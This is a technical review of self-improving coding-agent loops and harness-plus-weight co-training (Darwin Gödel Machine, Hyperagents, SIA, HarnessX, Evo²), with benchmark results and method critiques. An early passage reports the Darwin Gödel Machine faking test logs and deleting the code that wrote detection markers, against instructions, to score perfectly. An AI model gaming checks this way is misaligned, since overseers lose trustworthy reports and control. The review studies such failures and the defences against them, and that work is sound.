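Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, SICA's score rose from 17 to 53 percent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real faults in Python software. Three consecutive versions scored 44, 27 and 53 percent. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven points, so small differences between versions mean little, but the fall to 27 was probably caused by a bad edit.

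The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs cannot be produced in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests instead. It archives every version that can still edit code. It picks parents from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few children, but every version keeps some chance of being picked, so the system can also branch from weaker ones. The chosen parent reads its own test logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its code.

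After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and SICA's rule would have abandoned both. A variant without the archive did worse, as did one in which the original agent made all the edits. The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original harness scored 19.0 percent and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent.

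The Darwin Gödel Machine also cheated, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by its co-developer Sakana AI. An agent wrote a fake log of passing software tests it had never run, and later took the result as genuine because the log had become part of its context. The researchers tried to use the loop itself to fix this. They had the harness insert special markers whenever the agent used a tool, so that markers in the model's own text would show it was imitating a tool call. One version actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits because it had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

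The researchers had already hidden the checking code because Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could read it. But the agent could still edit the logging that the check relied on. The researchers caught the cheat because the archive records every change. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

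Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question the use of an agent's own score to choose parents. They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology, and estimate the agent's promise by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

estimated promise = S / (S + F)

S and F are the numbers of passed and failed tests. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, but its two children pass 20 and 22. Agent B passes 24, and its children pass 33 and 36. A has the better score, but its clade passes 40 percent of its tests and B's passes 52 percent, so the system would usually build on B. To choose, the system draws a random number for each agent from a probability distribution based on S and F, then picks the agent with the highest number. Agents with few tests have wide distributions, so they also have a chance of being picked.

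The pooled estimate correlated with later improvement at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The measures that SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use correlated at between 0.27 and 0.44. Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of a clade's promise would be enough to imitate the Gödel machine, if proofs use no resources and only the final agent counts. A real loop has only the estimate, which for an agent without descendants is just its own score.

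In their comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the new system's best agent scored 56.67 percent and the two rivals' best agents scored 53.33 and 50. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* says they used a 60-task subset, which makes the gaps two and four tasks. SICA had also run into repeated errors after using 45 percent of its budget. The reduction in computing is more impressive, as the new system used 2.38 times fewer processor-hours. Part of that reduction probably comes from testing one agent on one task at a time, which lets the loop drop a bad candidate early. Scores from separate papers are even harder to compare. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists a later system at 78.3 percent on 60 tasks, but that system used a newer model.

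### Making the editing procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the handwritten procedure that analyzes failures and decides what the next edit should do. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves this procedure into the code that the agent may edit. One program contains a task agent, which does the scored work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

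The first tests of the editable procedure used two tasks outside software engineering. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.710. On writing reward functions to train a simulated robot, it rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to these tasks by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the differences were not statistically significant. The editable procedure therefore did about as well without human tailoring.

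A further experiment tested whether the meta agent had become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues froze meta agents from the earlier runs and gave them 50 rounds on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent had a median score of 0, while the evolved ones reached 0.620 even when they started from the original task agent. Transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the new editing procedure. The evolved meta agents had written a tracker for past scores and a memory of which changes had worked.

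This is some of the better evidence that a loop can improve its own ability to improve, but the 0.620 exaggerates the effect. The original grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a meta agent could gain a lot by fixing the format. When both versions could keep revising themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved one finished at 0.640 and the original at 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The underlying model and the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stayed fixed in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

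### Five tasks out of a hundred

In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* reported an experiment that applied the Meta-Harness approach to Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. The solver was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, and the editor was Claude Opus 4.8. Each task supplies documents and asks for a piece of legal work, such as a memo or a draft contract, which a third model grades against a long list of criteria.

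Each candidate was a copy of the current best harness with one new mechanism. The loop ran it three times on each of 24 development tasks and calculated

score = criterion pass rate + 0.5 × whole-task success rate − 0.005 × millions of tokens used

A candidate replaced the current best only if it scored at least one percentage point higher, slightly more than the noise that remained after three runs. At one point the loop promoted a worse harness anyway, because it compared the new score with one from before the cost weight changed.

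Across all 100 held-out tasks, the share of criteria that the work met rose from 63.4 to 80.1 percent. The share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 0 to 5.0 percent.

Tasks have about 63 criteria on average, so a pass rate of 80.1 percent leaves 12 or 13 failures on a typical task. If failures were spread at random, the chance of meeting every criterion on such a task would be less than one in a million. The actual rate is much higher because failures cluster in some tasks, leaving others with none. With random failures, the model would have to meet about 98.9 percent of the criteria to succeed on half the tasks.

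A repair can also raise one figure without raising the other. Suppose the model writes a good memo but saves it under the wrong name, so the judge finds no file and gives it 0 out of 63. A harness that corrects the name might raise this to 50. About 21 such corrections would account for the entire rise in the criterion pass rate without completing a single task. A lawyer would much rather have 50 points covered than none, but would still have to find the missing 13.

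Hugging Face places the improved model between Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5.4 percent) and Claude Opus 4.6 (4.2 percent) on whole-task success. Five successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent, so this ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. The evidence that the criterion pass rate rose is much stronger.

### What the edits do

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts changes by the component they affect, such as memory, tools or workflow. Sorting them by the failure they address makes it easier to see where the gains come from:

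| Kind of edit | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and delivery | Good output that other code can't read or find | Moving a finished document to the folder the judge checks (Hugging Face) |
| Retries | A failed attempt that ends the task | Using earlier attempts to guide the next one (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Tool design | Actions that are slow, clumsy or impossible | Replacing one passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file (Zhang and colleagues) |
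| Context management | Missing or badly chosen information | Describing the machine in the first prompt (Lee and colleagues) |
| Verification | Errors the model could catch on a second look | Showing the model examples that contradict its first answer (Lee and colleagues) |

Some edits fit more than one row. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes wrote a long document in pieces, and each piece overwrote the one before, so the judge saw only the final piece. One candidate harness recovered the earlier pieces from the trace and reassembled the document. On a compliance manual, this raised the share of criteria met from 46.5 to 92.1 percent without calling the model again. The edit both repairs delivery and compensates for a badly designed writing tool.

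On the legal benchmark, five of the six best harnesses came from changes to code, not prompts. Putting documents where the judge would find them produced the largest single gain, from 72.8 to 79.2 percent on the development tasks. But the editor tried 14 changes to code alone and only four to prompts alone, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the two.

Code also transferred better than prompt advice. Hugging Face took a harness from partway through the search and ran it unchanged on other models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same family as the original model, gained 14.4 points. Nemotron-3 Ultra, from a different family, gained only 0.4. Repairing malformed tool calls stopped Nemotron's crashes, but the prompt advice written for DeepSeek cancelled most of that gain by making it worse at tasks it could already finish.

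### Can a harness add knowledge?

These results suggest that a harness can only remove obstacles to using abilities the model already has. Hugging Face leans towards this view and describes its solver as "mismanaged, not outmatched". With the same judge and tasks, the same model met 3.5 percent of the criteria in one general-purpose harness and 80.1 percent in the evolved one, although its legal knowledge was the same in both.

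Robeyns and colleagues ran their loop, SICA, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions and found little improvement. The system averaged 76 percent, although o3-mini, the reasoning model it could call on, scored 87 and 79 percent on the two tests by itself. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps in the harness interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

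This goes too far as a claim about knowledge, though. In the invoice example, a file listing which suppliers write decimals with a comma contains facts that may not be in the weights. One of the hyperagents built something similar while designing rewards for the robot. It wrote notes on which variables the simulator accepts and how to scale rewards. These notes, which people had not supplied, eliminated the errors that had stopped its programs from compiling.

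In other cases, people supply the knowledge and the loop improves how it is presented. One of Meta-Harness's classification tasks is to predict criminal charges from descriptions of Chinese legal cases. The solver got 7 percent right without examples, 29 percent with all the labelled examples in its prompt, and 45 percent with the evolved harness. The examples supplied knowledge the model lacked, and the loop gained another 16 points by selecting them well. The evolved harness lists every possible charge, shows a relevant example of each, and puts similar cases with different charges side by side.

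In the mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the loop a library of at least 500,000 solved problems and had it evolve a method for looking up useful ones. Average accuracy across five models rose from 34.1 to 38.8 percent on 200 olympiad-level problems. Ordinary keyword search of the same library reached 37.5 percent, so most of the gain came from having the library rather than from the evolved method.

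Knowledge can also come from the model that edits the harness. Opus 4.8 wrote the prompt advice for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and although the rules banned hints about particular tasks, general advice on legal drafting could still include something the solver didn't know. So unchanged weights don't prove that the solver already had all the knowledge. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model that edits its own harness achieved results comparable to Meta-Harness's on text classification. This suggests that a stronger editor isn't essential for that task, but the system also trains the model's weights.

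Some edits only use more computing, without adding knowledge or removing an obstacle. If a model solves a problem on 30 percent of attempts and a reliable test can recognise a correct answer, making five independent attempts raises the success rate to 83 percent, but more attempts don't help with problems the model never solves.

A harness helps less when the model already has the relevant facts but can't use them well. On one tax task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed about 30 of 107 criteria in every run, mostly because its calculations lacked depth and its citations were imprecise. Hugging Face thinks a better prompt might recover some of these points, but expects the rest to depend on the model.

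## Training the solver while rewriting its harness

When a harness loop runs out of useful edits, the remaining option is to train the model inside the harness. *SIA*, a May 2026 paper from the company Hexo Labs, describes a loop that can do both. Its editor reads the traces of each run and decides whether to rewrite the harness or update the solver's weights. If it updates the weights, it also chooses the training algorithm. The editor is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the solver is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

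A separate call to Sonnet writes the first harness from a description of the task. After that, each harness edit follows the recurrence

A<sub>g+1</sub> = F(A<sub>g</sub>, τ<sub>g</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>), E<sub>g</sub>, U)

A<sub>g</sub> is the harness in generation g, and τ<sub>g</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>) is the set of traces the solver produces in that harness with its current weights θ. E<sub>g</sub> contains the scores and error logs, and U is the task description. F is the editor, which returns a written diagnosis and a complete new harness. The weights affect the edit only through the traces and scores. If training stops the solver from making a certain mistake, it disappears from the traces, and nothing in the editor's input calls for code to work around it.

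A weight update keeps the harness fixed and trains a low-rank adapter of rank 32 on top of the frozen solver, using the solver's scored attempts in the current harness.

### Three tasks and three training algorithms

On the legal task, the system reads a description of a Chinese criminal case and must pick the correct charge from 191 options. The editor chose PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will turn out. These predictions let PPO credit or blame individual tokens in a long program. PPO also caps how much one update can change the model. According to *SIA*, PPO suited the task because attempts took little compute, the score was clear, and the cap kept the model close to code that already worked.

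The kernel task asks for a fast graphics-processor program, called a kernel, for an operation in AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Most attempts don't compile or run slowly, so most of a batch gives the training algorithm little to learn from. Here the editor chose entropic weighting, which gives attempt i a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

w<sub>i</sub> ∝ exp(r<sub>i</sub> / β)

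Suppose four kernels earn rewards of 0, 0, 0.1 and 1. The best one gets 47 percent of the total weight when β = 1 and 94 percent when β = 0.25. A small β therefore makes good use of a rare success, but the model may then learn from only one program. To prevent this, the algorithm adjusts β during training so that several attempts always contribute.

The denoising task is to fill gaps in measurements of gene activity. The editor chose GRPO, which, unlike PPO, needs no second network. The paper associates GRPO with tasks where attempts take little compute and the score arrives only at the end.

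These reasons are plausible but not entirely consistent. The paper's general guide recommends PPO when the model gets frequent rewards along the way, and GRPO for tasks such as classification, where attempts take little compute and get one final score. By that guide, the legal task should have used GRPO. The paper also doesn't test the reasons by repeating a task with a different algorithm, so we don't know how much the editor's choices mattered.

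| Task and score | Previous best | Initial harness | Harness edits only | Harness edits, then training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal classification, accuracy | 45.0% | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Kernel, 1,500 / runtime in microseconds | 1.292 | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Denoising, normalised quality | 0.240 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Harness edits account for most of the rise in the legal and denoising scores. On the kernel task, nearly all of the improvement came from training, which cut the runtime from 12,483 microseconds with harness edits alone to 1,017. The previous best kernel took 1,161 microseconds, so the harness-only kernel was more than ten times slower. Harness edits stopped helping long before the kernel was close to what the hardware allows, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b could not write a good kernel before training or because the harness search was poor.

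*SIA-W*, an ICML 2026 abstract about the same idea and the same three areas, gives quite different figures from *SIA* for what training adds to harness edits: 16 points on the legal task, a 19 percent shorter kernel runtime and a 19 percent improvement in denoising. In *SIA*, training cuts the kernel runtime by 91.9 percent. Training looks far more valuable when it follows a poor harness search. The *SIA-W* abstract omits the underlying scores, but if the final kernels were about equally fast, its harness-only kernel would have taken about 1,260 microseconds, compared with 12,483 in *SIA*.

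### Two lines of rounding code

The denoising result is the paper's clearest example of training finding something that harness edits had missed. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell, but it misses many of them, so an active gene can have a count of zero. MAGIC, a standard method, fills these gaps by averaging over similar cells.

The harness loop tuned MAGIC's settings, such as the number of neighbouring cells and averaging steps. It reached 0.241, almost the same as the previous best, and then stalled. The first trained version of the model wrote a program with two more lines that replaced negative values with zero and rounded everything to whole numbers, and the score rose to 0.289.

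Molecule counts are whole numbers, so averages of 0.2, 2.8 and −0.1 are rounded to 0, 3 and 0. If those are the true counts, rounding removes the error. But rounding can also increase the error, so *SIA* goes too far in calling it "trivially correct". If the true count is 1 and the average is 0.4, rounding down to 0 increases the squared error from 0.36 to 1. Rounding helps only when most averages are already within half a molecule of the truth, which is probably common in data that consist largely of zeros.

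The paper takes this as evidence that training adds knowledge to the weights that no harness edit can supply. But the two lines are ordinary code, and pasting them into the program that scored 0.241 and running it with the original model would probably keep most of the gain. A model of this size has almost certainly read that molecule counts are whole numbers, but it had not written that step into this program.

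Training may have found the step simply by trying more programs. Reinforcement learning samples many attempts, whereas the harness loop went through "several iterations" that mostly adjusted numbers. Saponati's agents similarly kept returning to the learning rate. *SIA* does not say how many programs each phase tried. It also reports only the best result from each phase, which favours whichever phase tried more programs.

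The fast kernel likewise runs equally fast whether or not anyone keeps the weights that produced it. The trained model can write such kernels, which would help with the next one, but the paper doesn't test it on another kernel. For these two tasks, training served as a search for programs. In a job such as reading invoices or answering customers, the model itself has to do the work every time, so the trained weights must be kept.

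On the legal task it is even harder to tell what the model learned. The harness edits had already added an ordinary text classifier, a support vector machine that works on short character sequences, and tuned its settings. Training then made the solver better at writing classification scripts. The paper also credits training with improving the model's understanding of similar charges, such as different kinds of theft, but better scripts alone could raise the accuracy. The researchers could check this by asking the trained model to classify cases without writing a script.

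### Training alone

No run in *SIA* trains the weights while keeping the initial harness. The results therefore show that training helped after harness edits had stalled, but not whether the two kinds of change reinforce each other. Testing that would require comparing four systems: the original, one with only the harness changed, one with only the weights trained, and one with both changes.

On the legal task, training added 20.1 points to a system with an evolved harness. If the changes reinforce each other, the same training should add less to the initial harness, leaving it below 33.6 percent. That might well have happened, but training alone might also have reached 60 percent, which would mean that the harness edits and the training were fixing many of the same faults. For the changes to reinforce each other on denoising, training alone would have to score below 0.096. A model that learned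 to choose sensible settings for MAGIC would probably exceed that easily, since the harness edits reached 0.241 mainly by choosing settings.

Still, there is good reason to expect harness improvements to help training somewhat. GRPO learns from differences within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails. If a model solves a task 1 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of eight-attempt groups contain a success. If a better harness raises the success rate to 30 percent, about 94 percent of groups contain both successes and failures. Fixing a parser or adding a tool can therefore let the model learn from a task it almost always failed before. The argument is strongest for systems whose initial performance is very low, as it was for all three of SIA's.

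The combined system also had a larger budget, since it got all the harness edits of the harness-only system plus a training phase. No run gave the harness-only system an equal amount of extra compute, perhaps with instructions to try changing something other than settings.

### The legal test cases

*SIA* lists 5,332 training cases and 913 test cases for the legal task and describes all its evaluations as using the held-out test split. But in its account of the weight updates, the system runs each attempt as a script against that same split, so the answers to the test cases determined the rewards. The harness loop had already been guided by scores from the same evaluator, so the split was not really held out. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also lists SIA as having no held-out results.

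Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gain. With 913 cases and an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so picking the luckiest of several hundred equally good scripts might add four or five points, not the 20 observed. But training can also adapt the scripts to peculiarities of these cases, such as which charges are common among them. The paper doesn't say whether a script could read the answers, although one that copied them would presumably have scored much higher than 70.1 percent. So the scripts got better at these 913 cases, but it isn't known how much of the improvement would carry over to new ones. Running the final script on a few hundred new cases would be an easy way to find out.

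The comparison with the previous best is also doubtful. The 45.0 percent figure matches the score of Meta-Harness's evolved harness, which selected labelled examples for a prompt. A support vector machine can learn from thousands of labelled cases at once, so SIA may have beaten that score partly by using more data.

The other two tasks have no separate test. This matters less for the kernel, which is meant to run fast on one fixed input shape. The denoising score comes from a single set of pancreas cells, and a program tuned to them may do worse on another tissue. *SIA* warns that two optimisers sharing one evaluator can settle on a combination that fails elsewhere.

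### One change after the other

On all three tasks, the editor began with harness edits and switched to training once those stalled. The paper describes no later return to the harness, although its diagrams show the editor moving freely between harness edits and weight updates. In the notation used earlier, the loop went from (θ, Σ) to (θ, Σ′) and then to (θ′, Σ′), without testing whether Σ′ was still the right harness for θ′.

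A search in this order can miss good combinations of harness and training. Suppose the invoice reader gets 36 of 50 invoices right, and the editor proposes a harness that asks the model to list every line item so that code can check whether the items add up to the total. The untrained model garbles the lists, so the count drops to 34 and the loop restores the old harness. Training in the old harness then raises the count to 39, but the model never practises writing lists. A loop that trained the model in the new harness before judging that harness might reach 44.

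Training the model separately for every harness would take far too much compute, so some compromise is necessary. *SIA* suggests switching between harness changes and weight updates more often, for example by updating the weights in the middle of a harness search. It also proposes training the component that chooses between them, which for now relies on Sonnet's general judgment. But more frequent switching creates more chances for the harness and the model to become mismatched, a problem *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) also describes.

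### HarnessX uses each trace twice

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) describes a loop that changes both the solver and its harness in the same round. The harness is built from small pieces of code attached to fixed points in a run, such as just before a model call or just after a tool returns a result. The editor, Claude Opus 4.6, can add, replace or remove one piece without rewriting the others. It works in four stages, condensing the traces, surveying the failures and the edits not yet tried, writing candidate harnesses, and criticising them. A fixed test then rejects any candidate that fails a task an earlier harness had solved.

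The summaries here are more detailed than the ones Lee and colleagues found barely helped Meta-Harness's editor, and they point back to the original traces, which may make condensing the traces less risky. When a single Opus agent replaced the four stages, it answered one fewer of 103 questions correctly than the full procedure did (86.4 percent compared with 87.4) and used 14 percent more text.

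With joint training switched on, a round goes as follows:

1. The solver attempts every task in the current harness, and a fixed evaluator scores the traces.
2. The traces go into a shared store, which keeps only those from recent rounds.
3. The editor reads the store and proposes a change to the harness.
4. GRPO uses the same store to update the solver's weights.
5. The next round starts with the new harness and the new weights.

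Running an agent on long tasks usually takes more compute than the weight update that follows. Reusing the harness loop's traces to train the model therefore adds relatively little compute, because the agent doesn't have to make any extra attempts.

HarnessX puts all recent attempts at a task into one GRPO group, whichever harness produced them. Normally, all the attempts in a group come from one model in one harness. Suppose two attempts in last week's harness both failed and two in today's both succeeded. If the attempts were grouped by harness, the rewards within each group would be identical and the model would learn nothing from them. In a single group, the average reward is 0.5, the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures get −1. The training procedure evaluates each attempt with the prompts and tools the solver had at the time, so the harnesses can have different tools.

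Comparing attempts made with different harnesses can reward or penalize the model for things it didn't do. If today's attempts succeed because the harness has a working web tool, the model gets credit for the tool. It is also penalized for last week's attempts, even though its decisions in them may have been sensible. The larger the effect of the harness, the less the reward reflects the model's own choices. *HarnessX* presents the mixture as a source of varied strategies for the model to learn from, which may be right, but it includes no comparison with groups that each use a single harness.

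The loop also uses the same traces to edit the harness and update the weights, but makes each change independently of the other. After each round, a harness designed for the old weights is paired with a model trained in old harnesses. Any mismatch appears in the next round's traces, so the loop has a chance to correct it. SIA did not have that chance because it switched only once.

### Five benchmarks with a frozen model

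Most of the results in *HarnessX* come from harness edits alone. The five benchmarks cover household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), shopping in a simulated store (WebShop), questions that require research on the web (GAIA), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) and customer service under a written policy (τ³-Bench). Each cell shows the initial success rate and the best one from any round, in percent:

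| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 83.6 → 94.8 | 76.9 → 97.8 | 53.0 → 97.0 |
| WebShop | 60.0 → 76.0 | 55.0 → 73.0 | 36.0 → 49.0 |
| GAIA | 73.8 → 83.5 | 73.8 → 73.8 | 20.3 → 37.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.4 → 87.3 | 45.5 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 41.8 |
| τ³-Bench | 89.6 → 95.0 | 76.2 → 90.7 | 93.5 → 94.6 |

The average gain is 14.5 points. On ALFWorld, a 9-billion-parameter model caught up with two much larger commercial ones, which suggests that its early failures came more from the harness than from planning. But the loop measured every gain on the same tasks it had used to choose its edits, and a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. *HarnessX* acknowledges that selection and overfitting may have inflated the figures.

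Reporting the best round also hides some sharp declines. GPT-5.4's success rate on GAIA had fallen to 49.5 percent by the end of the run, even though the loop rejects any edit that breaks a solved task. This can happen because a task passes if either of its two attempts succeeds. A task that the agent solves on 90 percent of attempts passes in 99 percent of rounds. If a bad edit cuts the success rate to 60 percent, the task still passes in 84 percent of rounds, so the check usually misses the damage. Several such edits in a row can ruin a harness before the check rejects one.

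The remedy was to keep several harnesses and send each task to the one that had done best on similar tasks. With this change, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.4 percent, its highest score of the run. However, that score relies on results from earlier rounds on the same 103 questions. A question from outside the set would go to the harness with the best overall record.

### What joint training added

*HarnessX* tests joint training only with Qwen3.5-9B, on GAIA and WebShop:

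| Benchmark | Initial | Harness only, best | Joint, best | Harness only, final | Joint, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 20.3 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 36.4 | 39.8 |
| WebShop | 36.0 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 50.0 |

Training added four or five points to the best scores and slightly less to the final ones. With about 100 tasks in each set, that is only four or five tasks, so the evidence for any benefit is suggestive at best. It is somewhat stronger because scores improved on both benchmarks, and on both the joint system stayed level with or ahead of the one without training after round 4. Training ran for only five steps a round, and more steps might have produced a larger gain.

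The paper predicts that training in a fixed harness would also reach a limit, because the model would never have access to the tools and information that a better harness provides. It has no training-only run to test this, so, like SIA, it can show what training adds to harness edits but not what harness edits add to training.

Two other systems published that summer have the same gap. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* compares a trained model with a frozen one on a single geometry problem, where the trained model scored 0.036 and the frozen one 0.022. *Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) alternates between repairing the harness and fine-tuning the model on good traces from the repaired harness. Across two models and three mathematics competitions, average accuracy was 54.2 percent with a harness designed by people and 58.5 percent with an evolved one. It rose to 73.5 percent after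 a round that included fine-tuning and to 78.9 percent after another. *Co-Harness* describes these gains as compounding, but the second round added only 5.4 points after the first had added 15.0. Fine-tuning in the original harness might also have produced much of the rise.

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessForge*, do compare their joint system with methods that only train. Their editor, GPT-5.5, revises the harness, and the loop then trains a separate adapter for each harness that survives, using successful traces from that harness. The aim is a model that works well in one particular harness rather than a better model in general. With a 4-billion-parameter solver, the success rates in percent were:

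| Benchmark | Best harness-only method | Best training-only method | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop (using several tools in sequence) | 44.6 | 49.7 | 52.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by search) | 30.3 | 39.7 | 42.0 |
| TMDB (querying a film database) | 45.0 | 64.0 | 76.0 |
| API-Bank (calling software services) | 54.4 | 72.8 | 77.2 |

Training alone beat harness edits alone on all four benchmarks, and on three of them it came within five points of the joint system. The joint system beat harness edits alone by 8 to 31 points, but it beat training alone by only 2 to 12. SIA and HarnessX report only harness-only and joint results, so readers can't tell how much of the joint system's gain training alone would have produced.

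This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of changing both the model and the harness, because the methods that change only one come from other research groups. HarnessForge might be ahead because it edits harnesses better or trains better, rather than because it does both. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing one system's evolved rules and trained weights separately and together.

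## Training the editor on the results of its own edits

SIA and HarnessX train the solver, but their editor remains a commercial model that is no better at editing in the last round than in the first. Every round produces an edit and a score change that followed it, which could be used to train the editor, and *Evo²* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this. The system, which came out of Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois in October 2026, runs two copies of the same open model, Qwen3.8-27B. One is the solver, whose weights never change, while the other edits the solver's harness and is trained on the results.

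The paper calls this "weight-harness co-evolution", but the weights and the harness belong to different models. The solver moves from (θ, Σ) to (θ, Σ′), with its weights θ fixed, as in any harness loop. Unlike those loops, this one also updates a third quantity, the editor's weights.

### Proposer and Reflector

The editor has two roles, Proposer and Reflector, which use the same weights with different prompts. A cycle starts from a harness in the loop's archive and has four steps:

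1. The Proposer reads the harness and its test results, decides what to improve and edits the code.
2. The solver attempts a set of tasks in the edited harness, and the evaluator scores it.
3. The Reflector reads the new code, the change in score, and traces of some successes and failures. It then orders a revision, a borrowing from another branch of the search, or no change.
4. If the Reflector ordered a change, the Proposer carries it out, and the evaluator scores the result.

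Borrowing, which Xu and colleagues call crossover, uses a library of short notes that describe mechanisms from other branches and the effect each one had. Suppose one branch of the invoice search now enlarges faint scans and another handles decimal commas. In an ordinary tree search, each method would have to be found again in the other branch. With crossover, the Reflector can pick the method from the library, and the Proposer adapts it to the current code.

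### Score after minus score before

The reward for an edit is

r = V(h′) − V(h)

where V is the share of tasks solved, h is the harness before the edit and h′ is the harness after it. The Reflector's reward has the same form. In its case h is the harness it examined, and h′ is the one the Proposer produced by following its order.

Suppose the invoice harness gets 31 of 50 invoices right, a score of 0.62. The Proposer adds code that treats every comma as a decimal point. This fixes the German invoices but breaks American ones such as "1,240.00", and the score drops to 0.56 (28 of 50). The Proposer's reward is 0.56 − 0.62 = −0.06. The Reflector identifies the broken American totals in the traces and instructs the Proposer to apply the rule only when the comma comes just before the last two digits. The score rises to 0.72 (36 of 50), so the Reflector and the Proposer each receive a reward of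 0.72 − 0.56 = +0.16 for the revision, although the harness scores only 0.10 higher than it did at the start of the cycle.

The training algorithm, GRPO, removes most of the apparent incentive to break the harness and then repair it. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so all the Reflector's orders in a comparison start from the same broken harness. If four orders lead to 36, 34, 31 and 27 correct invoices, the average is 32, and the advantages are +0.08, +0.04, −0.02 and −0.10 regardless of the earlier count. The earlier score matters only in comparisons with outcomes whose reward is fixed in advance, which are leaving the harness alone (zero) and making an edit that doesn't run (a penalty).

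A more serious weakness is that the reward counts only the immediate result of each edit. Two edits that lowered the score led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, and Evo² would have trained its Proposer to avoid them. Evo² does keep weak harnesses in its archive as possible starting points, so its search can still build on them.

The Reflector also has to meet a condition to earn credit for a gain: the traces must contain evidence that the mechanism it ordered ran. Suppose it orders a second reading of blurred scans, and the Proposer writes the function but never calls it. On the next run, the solver happens to get 38 invoices right instead of 36. The Reflector's reward is zero because the function never ran. Without the condition, it would earn +0.04, and training would make such orders more likely. The condition applies only to gains, so a drop due to chance still counts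 against the Reflector. It also doesn't establish that the mechanism caused the gain, since a function that ran once, on an invoice the solver would have read correctly anyway, would pass.

### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce edits and diagnoses that led to good scores during the search. Xu and colleagues also rescue some attempts that failed for trivial reasons. If the model described an edit in its reasoning but never issued the command, they extract the edit. If a later edit in a series was malformed, they restore the harness to its state after the last valid edit and let the model continue from there. Rescued edits have to run and be scored like any others.

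The second stage trains both roles at once with GRPO. The system can score an instruction from the Reflector only after a Proposer has carried it out, so a frozen copy of the editor from the start of the round plays whichever role is not being trained. When the round ends, the newly trained weights replace the frozen copy.

New harnesses keep entering the pool of starting points. The original harness has a fixed share of the draws, and each of the others gets a weight of roughly |V − 0.5|, where V is the fraction of its tasks it solves. A harness that solves 80 or 20 percent of its tasks is therefore drawn about three times as often as one that solves 60 percent. As a result, the editor's training covers both refining good harnesses and repairing bad ones.

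### What training added

The rivals were four harness searches: SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and GEA, in which several evolving agents share experience. All four used the untrained Qwen3.8-27B as their editor. The two middle columns come from a separate experiment, which ran Evo²'s own search with an untrained and a trained editor. Scores are in percent, on tasks held out from the search:

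| Benchmark | Best rival | Evo², untrained editor | Evo², trained editor | Evo², main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 62.6 | 61.8 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.0 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.0 | – | – | 58.0 |
| LoCoMo (questions about long conversations) | 56.2 | 47.2 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| LongMemEval (a second memory test) | 64.4 | 57.1 | 67.7 | 71.5 |

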